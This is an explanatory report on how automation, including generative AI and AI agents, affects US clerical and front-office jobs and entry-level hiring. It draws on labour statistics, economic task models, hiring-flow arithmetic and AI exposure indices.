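# Automation of Front-Office and Clerical Work and Its Effect on Entry-Level Jobs

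## What front-office and clerical work is, and who starts a career in it

Front-office work is work that deals directly with customers, patients, guests or callers, such as check-in, reception and customer service. Clerical work is the handling of an organisation's routine information, such as scheduling, data entry, filing, billing and order processing. US official statistics group both under office and administrative support, along with bank tellers, postal workers and shipping clerks. The group held 19.3 million jobs in 2024, according to the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Most of these jobs require a high school diploma and a few weeks of training, and many people without a degree find their first office job among them. Employers have been automating parts of the work for decades. Since ChatGPT made generative AI (software that composes text, speech or images on request) widely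 available in late 2022, economists have been asking whether the newest round of automation is eliminating these first jobs.

### Six jobs and what fills an hour in them

A receptionist answers the phone, checks in visitors, tells colleagues when their visitors have arrived, moves appointments and types new customers' details into a database. Other duties depend on the workplace. According to *Receptionists*, a profile in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers handbook, a receptionist in a doctor's office may handle billing and insurance payments, while one in a large company may issue visitor passes and control who gets into the building. Healthcare and social assistance employs 42 percent of all receptionists. Hotel desk clerks do a similar job. *Information Clerks*, another of the bureau's profiles, lists their duties as checking guests in and out, assigning rooms, taking payment, changing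 reservations and dealing with complaints.

Customer service representatives handle complaints, process orders and answer questions, usually by phone or chat and with the customer's account open. Medical secretaries do much of the scheduling in clinics. They also take simple medical histories, arrange hospital admissions and process insurance payments. They need to know medical terms and codes, which take several months to learn, according to the bureau's *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*, compared with a few weeks of training for an ordinary secretary.

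Data entry keyers, who have the narrowest job of the six, copy information from forms, invoices or scans into a database and check it for errors. General office clerks have the most varied duties, which often change from day to day with the employer's needs. The bureau's *General Office Clerks* lists tasks from sorting mail and answering phones to preparing bills and entering data.

These lists overlap a good deal. Receptionists, hotel clerks and general clerks all type records into databases, so the number of people with the title "data entry keyer" badly understates how much data entry is done. Job titles also understate the amount of scheduling, which the statistics hardly ever count as a separate occupation.

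### Size, pay and who holds the jobs

The figures below come mainly from the occupation profiles and from the bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines*. The pay figure for medical secretaries comes from *National Wages*, a page of O*NET OnLine, the government's occupational database.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Median yearly pay, 2025 | Usual entry requirement | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 |
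|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | $44,770 | High school diploma | −5.3% |
| General office clerks | 2,600,000 | $45,010 | High school diploma | −6.0% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 947,500 | $38,010 | High school diploma | −1.7% |
| Medical secretaries | 850,000 (2024) | $45,930 | High school diploma, longer training | +4% (2024–34) |
| Hotel desk clerks | 264,600 | $35,070 | High school diploma or none | +2% |
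| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | $41,340 | High school diploma | −25.5% |

These six occupations total about 7.5 million jobs, and each pays less than the median for all US workers, $50,980. Data entry keyers, who are often mentioned in discussions of automation, are the smallest group. Customer service representatives outnumber them twenty to one, so changes in customer service affect the total number of jobs far more.

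Entry requirements for hotel desk clerks are low in practice as well as on paper. *Hotel, motel, and resort desk clerks*, from the bureau's 2025 survey of job requirements, reports that 47.0 percent of these jobs had no minimum education requirement. Only 22.4 percent required prior work experience, so more than three in four were open to somebody who had never worked. On-the-job training was required in 97.4 percent.

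Most people who hold these jobs, though, are not beginners. Data USA's *Receptionists & information clerks*, which repackages census data, gives an average age of 39.1 for receptionists in 2024 and reports that 88.9 percent of them were women. Data USA's *Hotel, motel, & resort desk clerks* gives an average age of 35.9 for hotel clerks. These ages are rough, since Data USA counts a third more receptionists than the bureau does and fewer than half as many hotel clerks. Even so, averages this high are unlikely if most front-desk workers are in their early twenties. Many people start at the front desk, but many others stay there or arrive later in life.

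Part-time work, which the bureau defines as usually working less than 35 hours a week, is common among hotel clerks, file clerks and general office clerks. Most receptionists work full time. About 17 percent of all workers were part-time in 2025.

### A decline that began before generative AI

Some of the fastest-shrinking occupations in the country are office jobs that earlier machines had already reduced. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* lists 40,400 word processors and typists, 35,400 switchboard operators and 3,500 telephone operators, and the bureau expects each group to lose at least a quarter of its jobs by 2035. Emily Rolen, the lead economist for the bureau's employment projections, described the last several rounds of projections for office work as a story of "productivity-enhancing technologies, limiting demand for employment" (quoted in Jamaica Gleaner,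 2026).

The Bureau of Labor Statistics released its latest *Employment Projections* (2026) in August 2026. It projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0 percent, between 2025 and 2035, while total US employment grows 3.5 percent. No other major occupational group is projected to lose as many jobs or shrink as fast. The bureau expects automation tools, "including those powered by AI", to reduce demand for several occupations in the group.

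The direction of the bureau's projection is more reliable than the exact figure. The bureau's economists assume full employment in 2035 and technological progress in line with the past. They adjust for new technologies only where the evidence is convincing, and they have no data on how AI will raise productivity in one industry compared with another. If technology advances much faster than it has historically, they write, their methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results". The 4.0 percent is therefore best read as a continuation of the old trend with light adjustments for AI, and it can't be used to determine whether AI is having a new effect.

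The bureau's projections can change considerably between editions and differ widely from later job counts. In the 2024–34 round, the bureau expected secretaries outside law, medicine and executive offices to lose 30,800 jobs. A year later it expected them to lose 114,100, although the projected decline for the whole office group barely changed. An older edition of the bureau's *Customer Service Representatives* started from 2,982,900 jobs in 2022 and projected a loss of 162,700 by 2032. The 2025 count is already about 317,000 lower than the 2022 figure, nearly twice the loss expected for the full decade. Some of that gap may come from changes in measurement, because the bureau does not build successive editions as a consistent series. The count also can't establish the cause of the fall, which could be AI, older self-service software, call centres moving abroad or the end of a pandemic hiring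 boom.

### The technologies that took over the work, in order

Phone menus came first. A recorded voice offers options, the caller presses a key, and the system plays an answer or routes the call. This works only if callers' reasons for calling fit a short list written in advance. It replaces very little of a switchboard operator's job beyond asking which department the caller wants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still lists automated phone systems among the reasons for the decline in general office clerk jobs.

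Self-service kiosks and web booking instead hand the clerk's typing to the customer. A hotel guest, for example, enters a name, picks a room and pays. The organisation needs a single up-to-date database of rooms, seats or appointments that the public can write to directly, and customers who are able and willing to use it. The effect on jobs depends a lot on demand. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects online ordering and self-service to hold down the number of order clerks, and projects that their jobs will fall 17 percent by 2035. But it projects slight growth in jobs for hotel desk clerks because it expects people to travel more.

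Scripted software robots, which vendors sell as robotic process automation, came next. They repeat a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes across several applications, such as opening an email, copying the invoice number, pasting it into the accounting system and pressing save. They need inputs that always look the same, screens that do not change, and rules that somebody can write out in full, so a redesigned form can break them. Optical character recognition software first has to turn images of paper documents into text. According to the trade news site TechInformed, the bureau attributes the decline in data entry work to a mixture of optical character recognition, data capture on mobile devices, machine learning and AI.

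Chatbots let customers use automated services through conversation instead of forms. Early chatbots matched a customer's words to a list of expected questions and returned a reply that someone had written in advance. Those built on large language models compose their own answers and can handle questions nobody foresaw, but they need accurate, current documents to draw on, covering prices, opening hours and the refund policy. If a chatbot only answers questions, the customer still has to find a clerk or a web form to change a booking.

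An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools. Suppose a patient calls a clinic to move Thursday's appointment. The agent turns the speech into text, finds the patient's record, checks the doctor's calendar, enters the new time and sends a confirmation. It needs permission to read and change the clinic's records, a way to verify who is calling, and a written policy on what it may do alone. It also needs a person to take over cases that fall outside that policy, which is called escalation.

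Over this sequence, the systems have become easier for customers to use, who once had to press 2 for billing and can now speak in ordinary sentences. They also require more of employers, because an agent with access to the calendar and the payment system can do more damage than a phone menu. A good deal of a receptionist's time goes to tasks that none of the five technologies does, such as walking visitors to the right room and keeping an eye on the lobby.

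### Entry-level jobs, ladders, and the difference between stocks and flows

An entry-level job is one open to people with little or no experience. Researchers rarely observe this directly, so they use the worker's age (often 22 to 25, or under 30) or the job title instead. Both measures are imprecise. A 24-year-old may have worked at a hotel desk for five years, while a 45-year-old returning to work may be a beginner. Using age also limits the analysis to a small part of the workforce, since people aged 16 to 24 made up 12 percent of employed Americans in 2025.

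A job ladder is a sequence of jobs that leads from a first job to better-paid ones. The handbook profiles describe one for office work. Receptionists and general clerks may advance to secretary or administrative assistant, where median pay is $48,310, about $10,000 above a receptionist's. Executive secretaries, who earned a median of $74,260 in 2024, typically need several years in other administrative jobs first. Studies of gateway occupations (those from which workers without a degree often move into better-paid work) try to measure how many people actually advance.

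Employment is a stock, the number of people in a job at a given moment. Hires and separations are the flows that change it, where a separation is a departure of any kind, including quitting, retirement and dismissal:

employment at the end of the year = employment at the start + hires − separations

If 20 of an office's 100 clerks leave in a normal year, the manager must hire 20 to keep employment steady. If she hires only 12, employment falls to 92 without any dismissals, and the eight people who would otherwise have been hired bear the whole adjustment. The hiring rate, which is hires as a share of employment, drops by 40 percent, while employment drops by 8 percent.

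The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 1.7 million openings a year in office and administrative support over the decade, nearly all of them to replace people who leave. It also projects an average net loss of about 75,000 jobs a year. Employers could make that reduction by leaving roughly 4 percent of vacated jobs unfilled.

Even the number of office and administrative support workers is hard to measure over a short period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also runs a monthly survey of households, in which people report their own work. Its annual averages, published with *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, show these workers rising from 15.8 million in 2024 to 16.4 million in 2025. The projections tables imply a fall over the same year, from 19.3 million jobs to about 18.8 million. The levels differ partly because the survey counts people and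 the projections count jobs. The survey's rise is also uncertain, because the bureau warns that the 2025 averages rest on new population estimates and lack October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey. A single year's change in either series is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

### Why the missing hire is not an unemployed clerk

The household survey sorts everyone aged 16 and over into three groups. In 2025, 163.5 million people were employed, 7.3 million were unemployed, and 102.8 million were outside the labour force. People without a job count as unemployed if they are available for work and have either looked for it in the past four weeks or are waiting to be recalled from a layoff. The bureau classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their last job.

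Suppose four school-leavers who would have become receptionists a few years ago can't get hired as receptionists today. One has never worked and keeps applying, so the survey records her as unemployed with no previous occupation. Another once worked a summer as a cashier, so he is recorded as an unemployed sales worker. The third takes a job in a café and is counted as employed in food service. The fourth enrols in college, stops looking for work and leaves the labour force. Employers have hired four fewer receptionists, but the number of unemployed receptionists has not changed.

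This limits what we can learn from the unemployment rate for office workers. The Jamaica Gleaner reported that the rate was 4.0 percent in June 2026, up from 3.6 percent a year earlier but still below the rate for all workers. A low rate is some evidence against mass layoffs of experienced clerks, but almost no evidence about whether employers are still hiring beginners. Answering that question requires payroll headcounts by age and records of new hires.

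## What economic theory predicts for junior staff

Hiring records are hard to interpret without a theory of how automation affects hiring. In economic theory, the same software can raise or lower the number of clerks, and it can make it harder or easier for beginners to get hired. The effect depends largely on which tasks the software takes over and how much more of the service customers buy once it gets cheaper.

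### The task model and the condition on demand

Most economists who study automation start from the task model, which David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out in 2003 and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later developed. In this model a job is a bundle of tasks, and employers assign each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. When a machine takes over a task, workers lose that work, which economists call displacement. But the service now costs less to produce, so customers buy more of it, and employers need more people for the tasks machines can't do. New technology can also create work. Automated phone systems reduced the number of switchboard operators, but Bessen points out in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that firms then hired more receptionists to handle the conversations operators used to have.

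Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the condition under which employment rises. Suppose each worker produces A units and competition holds the price down to the labour cost, so that the price is w/A, where w is the wage. If customers buy D units at that price, the industry employs L = D/A workers. A one percent rise in A lowers the price by one percent and raises purchases by ε percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Employment therefore changes by about

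ε − 1 percent.

Jobs increase if ε is above one and decrease if it is below one. The price in this model covers only wages, so total spending on the service equals the wage bill, and employment rises only if customers spend more in total after the price cut than before.

Suppose a billing company has 100 clerks who each process 100 invoices a day. New software raises that to 125, and the company cuts its price by 20 percent. If customers respond by sending 10 percent more invoices, the company needs 88 clerks. It needs 100 if they send 25 percent more, and 112 if they send 40 percent more.

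The elasticity of demand can change as a market matures. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so employment grew. Once most people had all the cloth they wanted, further price cuts increased sales only a little. The industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though Bessen attributes some of the later losses to trade.

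The formula is a poor fit for much clerical work, because customers don't buy that work separately. Suppose front-desk labour makes up 5 percent of the cost of a clinic visit and software halves the labour needed per visit. The visit becomes at most 2.5 percent cheaper. Even if patients respond strongly and make 5 percent more visits, the clinic needs only about 53 receptionists for every 100 it had. Higher demand is therefore more likely to protect jobs at a company that sells billing or call handling than jobs at a clinic's front desk.

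### Bank machines and tellers

Bank tellers are the standard example of a job that survived automation because demand grew. US banks rapidly increased their use of automated teller machines from the mid-1990s. According to Bessen, the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose 43 percent. Together, these changes imply a fall of about 7 percent in urban tellers (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93), so the new branches made up for most of the loss. Bessen's national count shows no decline in teller jobs as the machines spread. Tellers came to handle less cash and sell more financial products to customers they knew.

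Banks also opened new branches because many states relaxed their limits on branches during the 1980s and 1990s, according to *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist. Banks would have opened some of these branches without ATMs, but the totals don't show how many.

Teller employment has fallen sharply since 2010, though estimates of the decline differ. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13 percent decline by 2035. The Michigan figure for 2010 may be too high, because the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* describes a drop of nearly 30 percent since 2010, which implies a starting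 point below 500,000. The bureau attributes the decline to banks closing branches as customers with online banking and mobile check deposit visit them less.

ATMs made bank branches cheaper to run, while mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit them. AI in customer service could have either effect. Software that helps a representative answer faster lowers the cost of each call, as ATMs did for branches. An AI agent that resolves a problem alone removes the need for a representative, so a lower price for the service does little to protect the representative's job.

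### When one automated task changes the value of the others

In the basic task model, an employer can automate one task without affecting the rest of the job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) drops that assumption and builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of production, in which every step has to go well for the product to have any value. As Alex Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the theory is named after the faulty O-ring that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the qualities of the separate tasks multiply, and a worker who hands one task to a machine can spend the time saved on the others.

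Suppose a refund takes four steps: verifying the caller, finding the order, deciding whether policy allows a refund, and explaining the decision. A representative who gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes about 66 percent of refunds without error. If software did the first two steps equally well, and she used the extra time to get the other two right 97 percent of the time, the success rate would rise to about 76 percent and her part of the job would become more valuable. If the software got each of its steps right only 70 percent of the time, the success rate would drop to about 46 percent even with her improvement, and the company might do better not to automate.

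Pay can therefore rise when a job is only partly automated. Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that exposure scores, which add up, task by task, how much of a job's work AI could do, overstate job losses when tasks are linked in this way. But the same links can make adoption sudden. Automating one step changes the payoff from automating the next, so an employer may hold off for years while the software steadily improves and then automate several steps at once.

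This protection works within a single call but is much weaker across different calls. A password reset and a disputed bill are separate pieces of work, even if the same person handles both. If simple calls take up 30 percent of 100 representatives' time and an AI agent settles those calls from start to finish, 70 representatives can handle the rest, and the other 30 keep their jobs only if customers start calling more.

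### Whether AI takes the simple tasks or the expert ones

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, examine how automation changes who is qualified for a job. They assume that a worker must be able to do every remaining task. Automating the simple tasks leaves a harder job that fewer people can do, so pay rises and employment falls. Automating the expert tasks opens the job to more people, which lowers pay and raises employment.

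The study's main example is clerical work. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting and inventory clerks, leaving accounting clerks with the problem-solving and inventory clerks mostly with counting and stocking. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Pay and employment also moved in opposite directions across the study's 303 occupations.

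Demand could explain part of this. Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity above one, but they acknowledge that accounting clerks may have declined in number because fewer, more productive clerks could meet the demand for bookkeeping. The growth of online retail probably also increased the need for inventory clerks, regardless of any change in the expertise the job required.

In the model, AI can change a customer service representative's job in two ways. If it answers the routine questions, she is left with disputed charges, angry callers and cases the rules don't cover. The job pays more, and a school-leaver no longer qualifies for it. If the software instead diagnoses faults in a customer's router and scripts her replies, she needs much less product knowledge. Her remaining work is closer to greeting customers, which *Expertise* lists among the tasks that nearly anyone can do. More people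 can then do the job, and it pays less.

Both versions assume that customer service representatives keep the leftover tasks. A company could instead send the hard cases to a few specialists in billing or technical support, and then even a job with valuable tasks left could disappear.

### Why beginners may lose their place first

Codified knowledge can be written down as rules or text, such as a refund policy or the steps for opening an account. Tacit knowledge, such as how to recognise when a caller's story is implausible, comes only with practice. New clerks rely mostly on codified knowledge, while experienced colleagues have both. Software that can use written instructions therefore competes most directly with new clerks.

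The argument is weaker if AI can acquire tacit knowledge as well. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that modern AI can, because it learns from examples and doesn't need a programmer to state the rules. A system trained on thousands of calls handled by a company's best representatives might pick up some of what those representatives could never explain. Experience would then protect workers less, and the advantage of senior staff could be temporary.

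Other models concern how beginners pay for their training. An employer that trains people risks losing them to a competitor. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano, describes the usual solution, in which juniors do useful routine work while they learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, and the associate accepts lower pay in return for learning the profession. If AI does the contract review, the associate has much less to offer in exchange for training.

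In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) work out when this arrangement survives by comparing what a fully trained worker produces with AI's help to what AI produces alone. If the first is more than e (about 2.72) times the second, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can end it.

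A simplified version shows where e comes from. Let a fully trained worker produce X a year, let r be the interest rate, and suppose a trainee earns nothing during training but can quit at any time and earn a living from what she has learned. To keep her, the employer teaches slowly. With s years of training left, she stays only if she can produce no more than X·e^(−rs) a year on her own. Over T years of training, the employer collects output with a present value of X·T·e^(−rT). This is largest when T = 1/r, in which case the trainee starts out producing X/e, or about 37 percent of a trained worker's output. An AI system that produces less than this on its own does not replace any of her work. If it produces more, she has to start at a higher level, which shortens the training and reduces what the employer earns from it.

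In this version of the model, the best training period is ten years at an interest rate of 10 percent. That may suit a law partnership, but a receptionist learns the job in a few weeks, so the employer has little training cost to recover. The model is more relevant to the later steps of the job ladder, some of which few front-office workers reach. Only 4 percent of tellers move into better-paid roles such as loan officer, according to the Burning Glass Institute.

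Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, finds that automating entry-level work can do harm even when the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. In his model, people are novices for one period and experts for the next, and each novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for. Suppose an expert needs ten units of routine work and machines do four, so she hires six novices. If machines take over a fifth unit, she hires five. The sixth novice finds work with a less skilled expert who previously had no staff. Every novice still has a job and total output rises, but novices learn from less skilled experts on average, which can slow growth for generations. The effect reverses if automation saves experts enough supervision time for them to take on more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better,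 though he notes that direct evidence on who now works with whom is scarce.

His examples come from banking, law and medicine. Something similar could happen to office staff. For instance, if a well-run insurer stopped taking trainees and they went to a badly run one, the change would not show up in a count of young clerks.

### The case that AI opens harder work to beginners

Some of the same economists also describe how beginners could gain. AI may take over juniors' menial work, but it may also raise what they can achieve. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo calls the outcome "a race between the two". If trained juniors become productive enough with AI, employers have more reason to hire and train them. Customer service experiments have found larger productivity gains for novices than for experienced staff, which is at least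 consistent with this.

Autor and Thompson make a related prediction for junior programmers, whose expert task (writing basic code) AI can now do. They expect lower starting pay but possibly more jobs, because people who know what they want to build could enter the field without deep technical skills. They also expect new forms of training if AI removes the entry-level jobs in many careers, and they point to apprenticeships, medical residencies and flight simulators as existing ways to gain experience outside an ordinary job. It is unclear who would pay for similar training for receptionists.

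Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about whether AI works alone. Ide summarises his research with Eduard Talamàs, which models firms where less knowledgeable workers pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable ones. In this model, AI that can't act on its own helps the least knowledgeable workers most, while autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. In a call centre, for example, software that suggests replies lets a new representative solve problems she would otherwise have passed on. An AI agent would take her place and pass the problems it can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. If companies are moving from assistants to agents, the gains novices made in experiments with assistants are weak evidence of what will happen to their jobs.

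### How a small cut in posts becomes a large cut in hiring

Most of these models compare the labour market before and after a new technology arrives. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) criticises the theoretical literature for covering little of the adjustment in between. That adjustment may be what matters most for young applicants.

An office can shrink without layoffs by not replacing everyone who leaves, and its turnover determines what share of openings applicants lose. Suppose 30 of an office's 100 clerks leave each year, and AI reduces the number it needs to 90. In the first year it hires 20 people instead of 30, a third fewer. After that, 30 percent of the 90 clerks leave each year, so it hires about 27.

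In the year of the cut, the percentage fall in hiring equals the percentage cut in posts divided by the separation rate, here 10/30. The same ten lost posts therefore have very different effects on applicants depending on turnover:

| Leavers per year, out of 100 clerks | Hires in the year the office shrinks to 90 | Change in hiring | Hires per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | −20% | 45 |
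| 30 | 20 | −33% | 27 |
| 15 | 5 | −67% | about 14 |
| 10 | 0 | −100% | 9 |

If fewer than ten people left, the office would have to dismiss staff or take longer to shrink. High turnover makes it easy to reduce staff without dismissals. Even for bank tellers, a shrinking occupation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave.

Hiring of beginners can fall by more than the table suggests. Suppose half of the original 30 hires had no experience. If the remaining work is harder and the manager gives only 8 of the 20 places to beginners, the number of beginners hired falls from 15 to 8, or by nearly half, while experienced clerks keep their jobs. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, interpret recent US data similarly, as showing fewer young people entering exposed occupations rather than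 more layoffs.

The pace of automation also affects hiring. If the office eliminates two posts a year for five years, annual hiring falls from 30 to about 26 and then settles at 27. If it eliminates all ten at once, hiring drops to 20 and recovers to 27 the following year, although the ten posts never come back. A rebound in hiring a year later would therefore not mean that the employer had reversed the automation.

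## Task ratings and usage records: how much clerical work AI could do and is doing

Economists use exposure scores to estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Most of these scores come from people or language models rating tasks one at a time. AI companies have also begun to publish scores based on what people use their products for.

### From a task list to a score

Most of these scores start from O*NET, which lists about 19,000 tasks for nearly 900 occupations. Researchers rate each task, then average the ratings within each occupation, usually giving more weight to tasks that take more time or that more workers do.

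*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, introduced a widely used scale for rating tasks. A task scores 1 if a large language model alone could let a worker do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would require software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. The scale rates potential gains in speed, so an employer might still need a clerk for every task that scores 1.

Dominski and colleagues use a more detailed method. A language model first splits each task into about five subtasks and estimates how long each one takes. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then answer three questions about every subtask. How much of the worker's time could AI save? Could AI complete the subtask to a professional standard without a person? Do people keep an advantage because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit judgement? Averaging the answers over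 a task's subtasks gives three percentages: time saved (A), completion without a person (B) and human advantage (C). The task's exposure is

E = [A + B + (100 − C)] / 3.

Subtracting C from 100 makes all three parts rise as AI improves. The models rate each task at four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and AI agents. Dominski and colleagues date the start of wide workplace use to March 2023 for chatbots, January 2025 for reasoning models and January 2026 for agents. The answers on time saved and completion also allow for cost, regulation and the typical employer's computer systems. Allowing for these lowers the average task score at the agent stage from 55.4 to 43.6.

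One of their examples, preparing a tax return, includes some data entry. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated that AI from before generative AI could save 45 percent of the time spent typing figures into tax software, and that agents could save 70 percent. But it rated only agents as able to do the typing without a person. Across the three models, the score for the whole task rose from 16.5 before generative AI to 69.2 with agents.

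The table below applies both methods to a receptionist's job. All the numbers are invented for illustration, and for simplicity each rating covers a whole task.

| Task | Share of time | Eloundou rating | Time saved (A) | Completed without a person (B) | Human advantage (C) | Exposure (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer calls and questions | 30% | 0.5 | 60 | 70 | 20 | 70 |
| Book and move appointments | 20% | 0.5 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 80 |
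| Enter customers' details | 10% | 0.5 | 80 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Write routine emails | 10% | 1 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| Greet and check in visitors | 20% | 0 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Escort visitors, watch the lobby | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The time-weighted average is 0.40 for the Eloundou ratings and 58 for the exposure scores. If the receptionist worked in a busier lobby and 20 percent of her day shifted from the phone to greeting visitors, her exposure score would drop to 48. Published scores don't reflect such differences because every receptionist in the country gets the same number.

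### Where clerical jobs stand

Dominski and colleagues report that average exposure in office and administrative support rose by 41 points between the first stage and the last, or by 38.0 points if small and large occupations count equally. Exposure rose by 50 points for customer service representatives, 48 for secretaries and administrative assistants, and 42 for bookkeeping clerks. The average across all occupations rose by about 33 points, from 12 to 45.

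Clerical work is therefore highly exposed, but not the most exposed. Computer programmers gained 64.7 points and dishwashers 9.0, while the increase for office work was close to those for business, legal and engineering jobs.

Agents may matter more for office work than for programming. Miscellaneous office support workers, a category that includes desktop publishers, gained 58.5 points in total, and 19 of those points came with the move from reasoning models to agents. Software developers gained almost as much in total, but only 11 points came with that move. A likely reason is that much office work consists of changing records in other software, which a chatbot can't do.

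The International Labour Organization's 2025 index, by Paweł Gmyrek and colleagues, also uses task ratings and covers occupations worldwide. It ranks clerical jobs as the most exposed group.

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, started from usage instead. They are researchers at Microsoft, and they analysed 200,000 anonymised American conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to O*NET's 332 broad work activities. An activity counts towards an occupation's score if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of usage. Its contribution is

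completion rate × share of conversations where AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity × importance to the occupation,

and the score is the sum of these contributions. Administrative support is among the groups with high scores, along with computing and sales.

The Microsoft researchers calculate each score twice, once for what the user wants to achieve and once for what the chatbot does, and then average the two. If a traveller asks Copilot how to change a hotel booking, the traveller's goal is to arrange a trip, but the chatbot is answering a customer's question, which is a desk clerk's job. In 40 percent of conversations, the user's goal and the chatbot's action had no activity in common, and the chatbot mostly explained, assisted and responded. Some front-office work may therefore move to AI because customers stop calling, without any employer deciding to automate it.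 In 2024, though, the traveller would probably still have needed a clerk to make the change.

### Feasible tasks and observed use

In March 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a measure called observed exposure that combines ratings with usage records. It counts tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated above zero and for which Claude gets enough work-related use. Automating use, where AI does the task in a worker's place, gets full weight, and complementary use, where AI helps the worker, gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by time.

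The receptionist in the table spends 70 percent of her time on tasks rated above zero. Suppose Claude's records show that people often use it to automate answering questions and often use it to help write emails, but use it too little for her other tasks to count. Because complementary use counts for half, her observed exposure would be 30 + 10/2 = 35 percent, half of what the ratings suggest is feasible.

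AI could feasibly do about 90 percent of the work in office and administrative jobs, but Claude's observed share is far lower. The gap is also clear in computing, where Claude is especially popular: 94 percent of the work is feasible and Claude covers 33 percent. For instance, Eloundou and colleagues gave the top rating to authorising drug refills and passing prescription details to pharmacies, but Anthropic hadn't seen Claude do this task. Anthropic lists several possible reasons for the gap, including weaknesses of the models, legal limits, and the need for special software or for a person to check the result.

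Cost can also keep employers from automating tasks that machines can do. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with workers on cost for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. Software is much cheaper to deploy than a robot, but a small clinic may still find that connecting an AI agent to its patient records costs more than it saves.

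Even so, two clerical occupations come near the top of Anthropic's ranking. Customer service representatives are second at around 70 percent, behind computer programmers at 75 percent, and data entry keyers are at 67 percent. Data entry keyers rank high because most of their job is a single task that Claude's users automate heavily.

### Why business traffic raises the customer service score

The high score for customer service comes largely from companies that build Claude into their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. When a customer types a question about a bill into a company's help page, the software can pass the question to Claude and display the reply. No representative takes part, so the exchange counts as automating use and gets full weight. If a representative had asked Claude to help word the reply, the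 exchange would have gotten half weight.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 percent of business use through its API was automated, compared with about 50 percent of use on its Claude.ai website. Office and administrative tasks made up a larger share of use on the API than on Claude.ai. According to Built In's *AI Probably Won’t Take Your Job — But Someone Using it Might*, customer service was still a major part of API use in 2026, especially automated support for payments and billing.

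A task counts toward the customer service score once Claude gets enough use for it, whether the requests come from a thousand companies or a handful of large ones. A score of around 70 percent therefore doesn't mean that AI has taken over that share of the work, and most representatives could still work for employers that have automated nothing. The score is good evidence that somebody has found automating these tasks worthwhile, but weak evidence of how widespread the practice is.

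The label "automated" also covers uses in which a worker is still involved. In its June 2026 release, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user gives Claude a task with little further input, such as translating a document, or asks for a few corrections, such as making an email more casual. A clerk who does this has handed over the task but still has her job. Her conversation gets the same weight as API traffic from a help page, which may involve no clerk at all.

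### How well the scores hold up

Ratings from different language models largely agree on which occupations are most exposed. Task scores from the three models that Dominski and colleagues used had correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, asked models quite different questions, such as how much tacit knowledge a task requires and how much data exists to train AI on it, but his scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. Older indices agreed much less. Schaal notes a correlation of only 0.31 between one based on patents and another based on AI's progress on standard tests.

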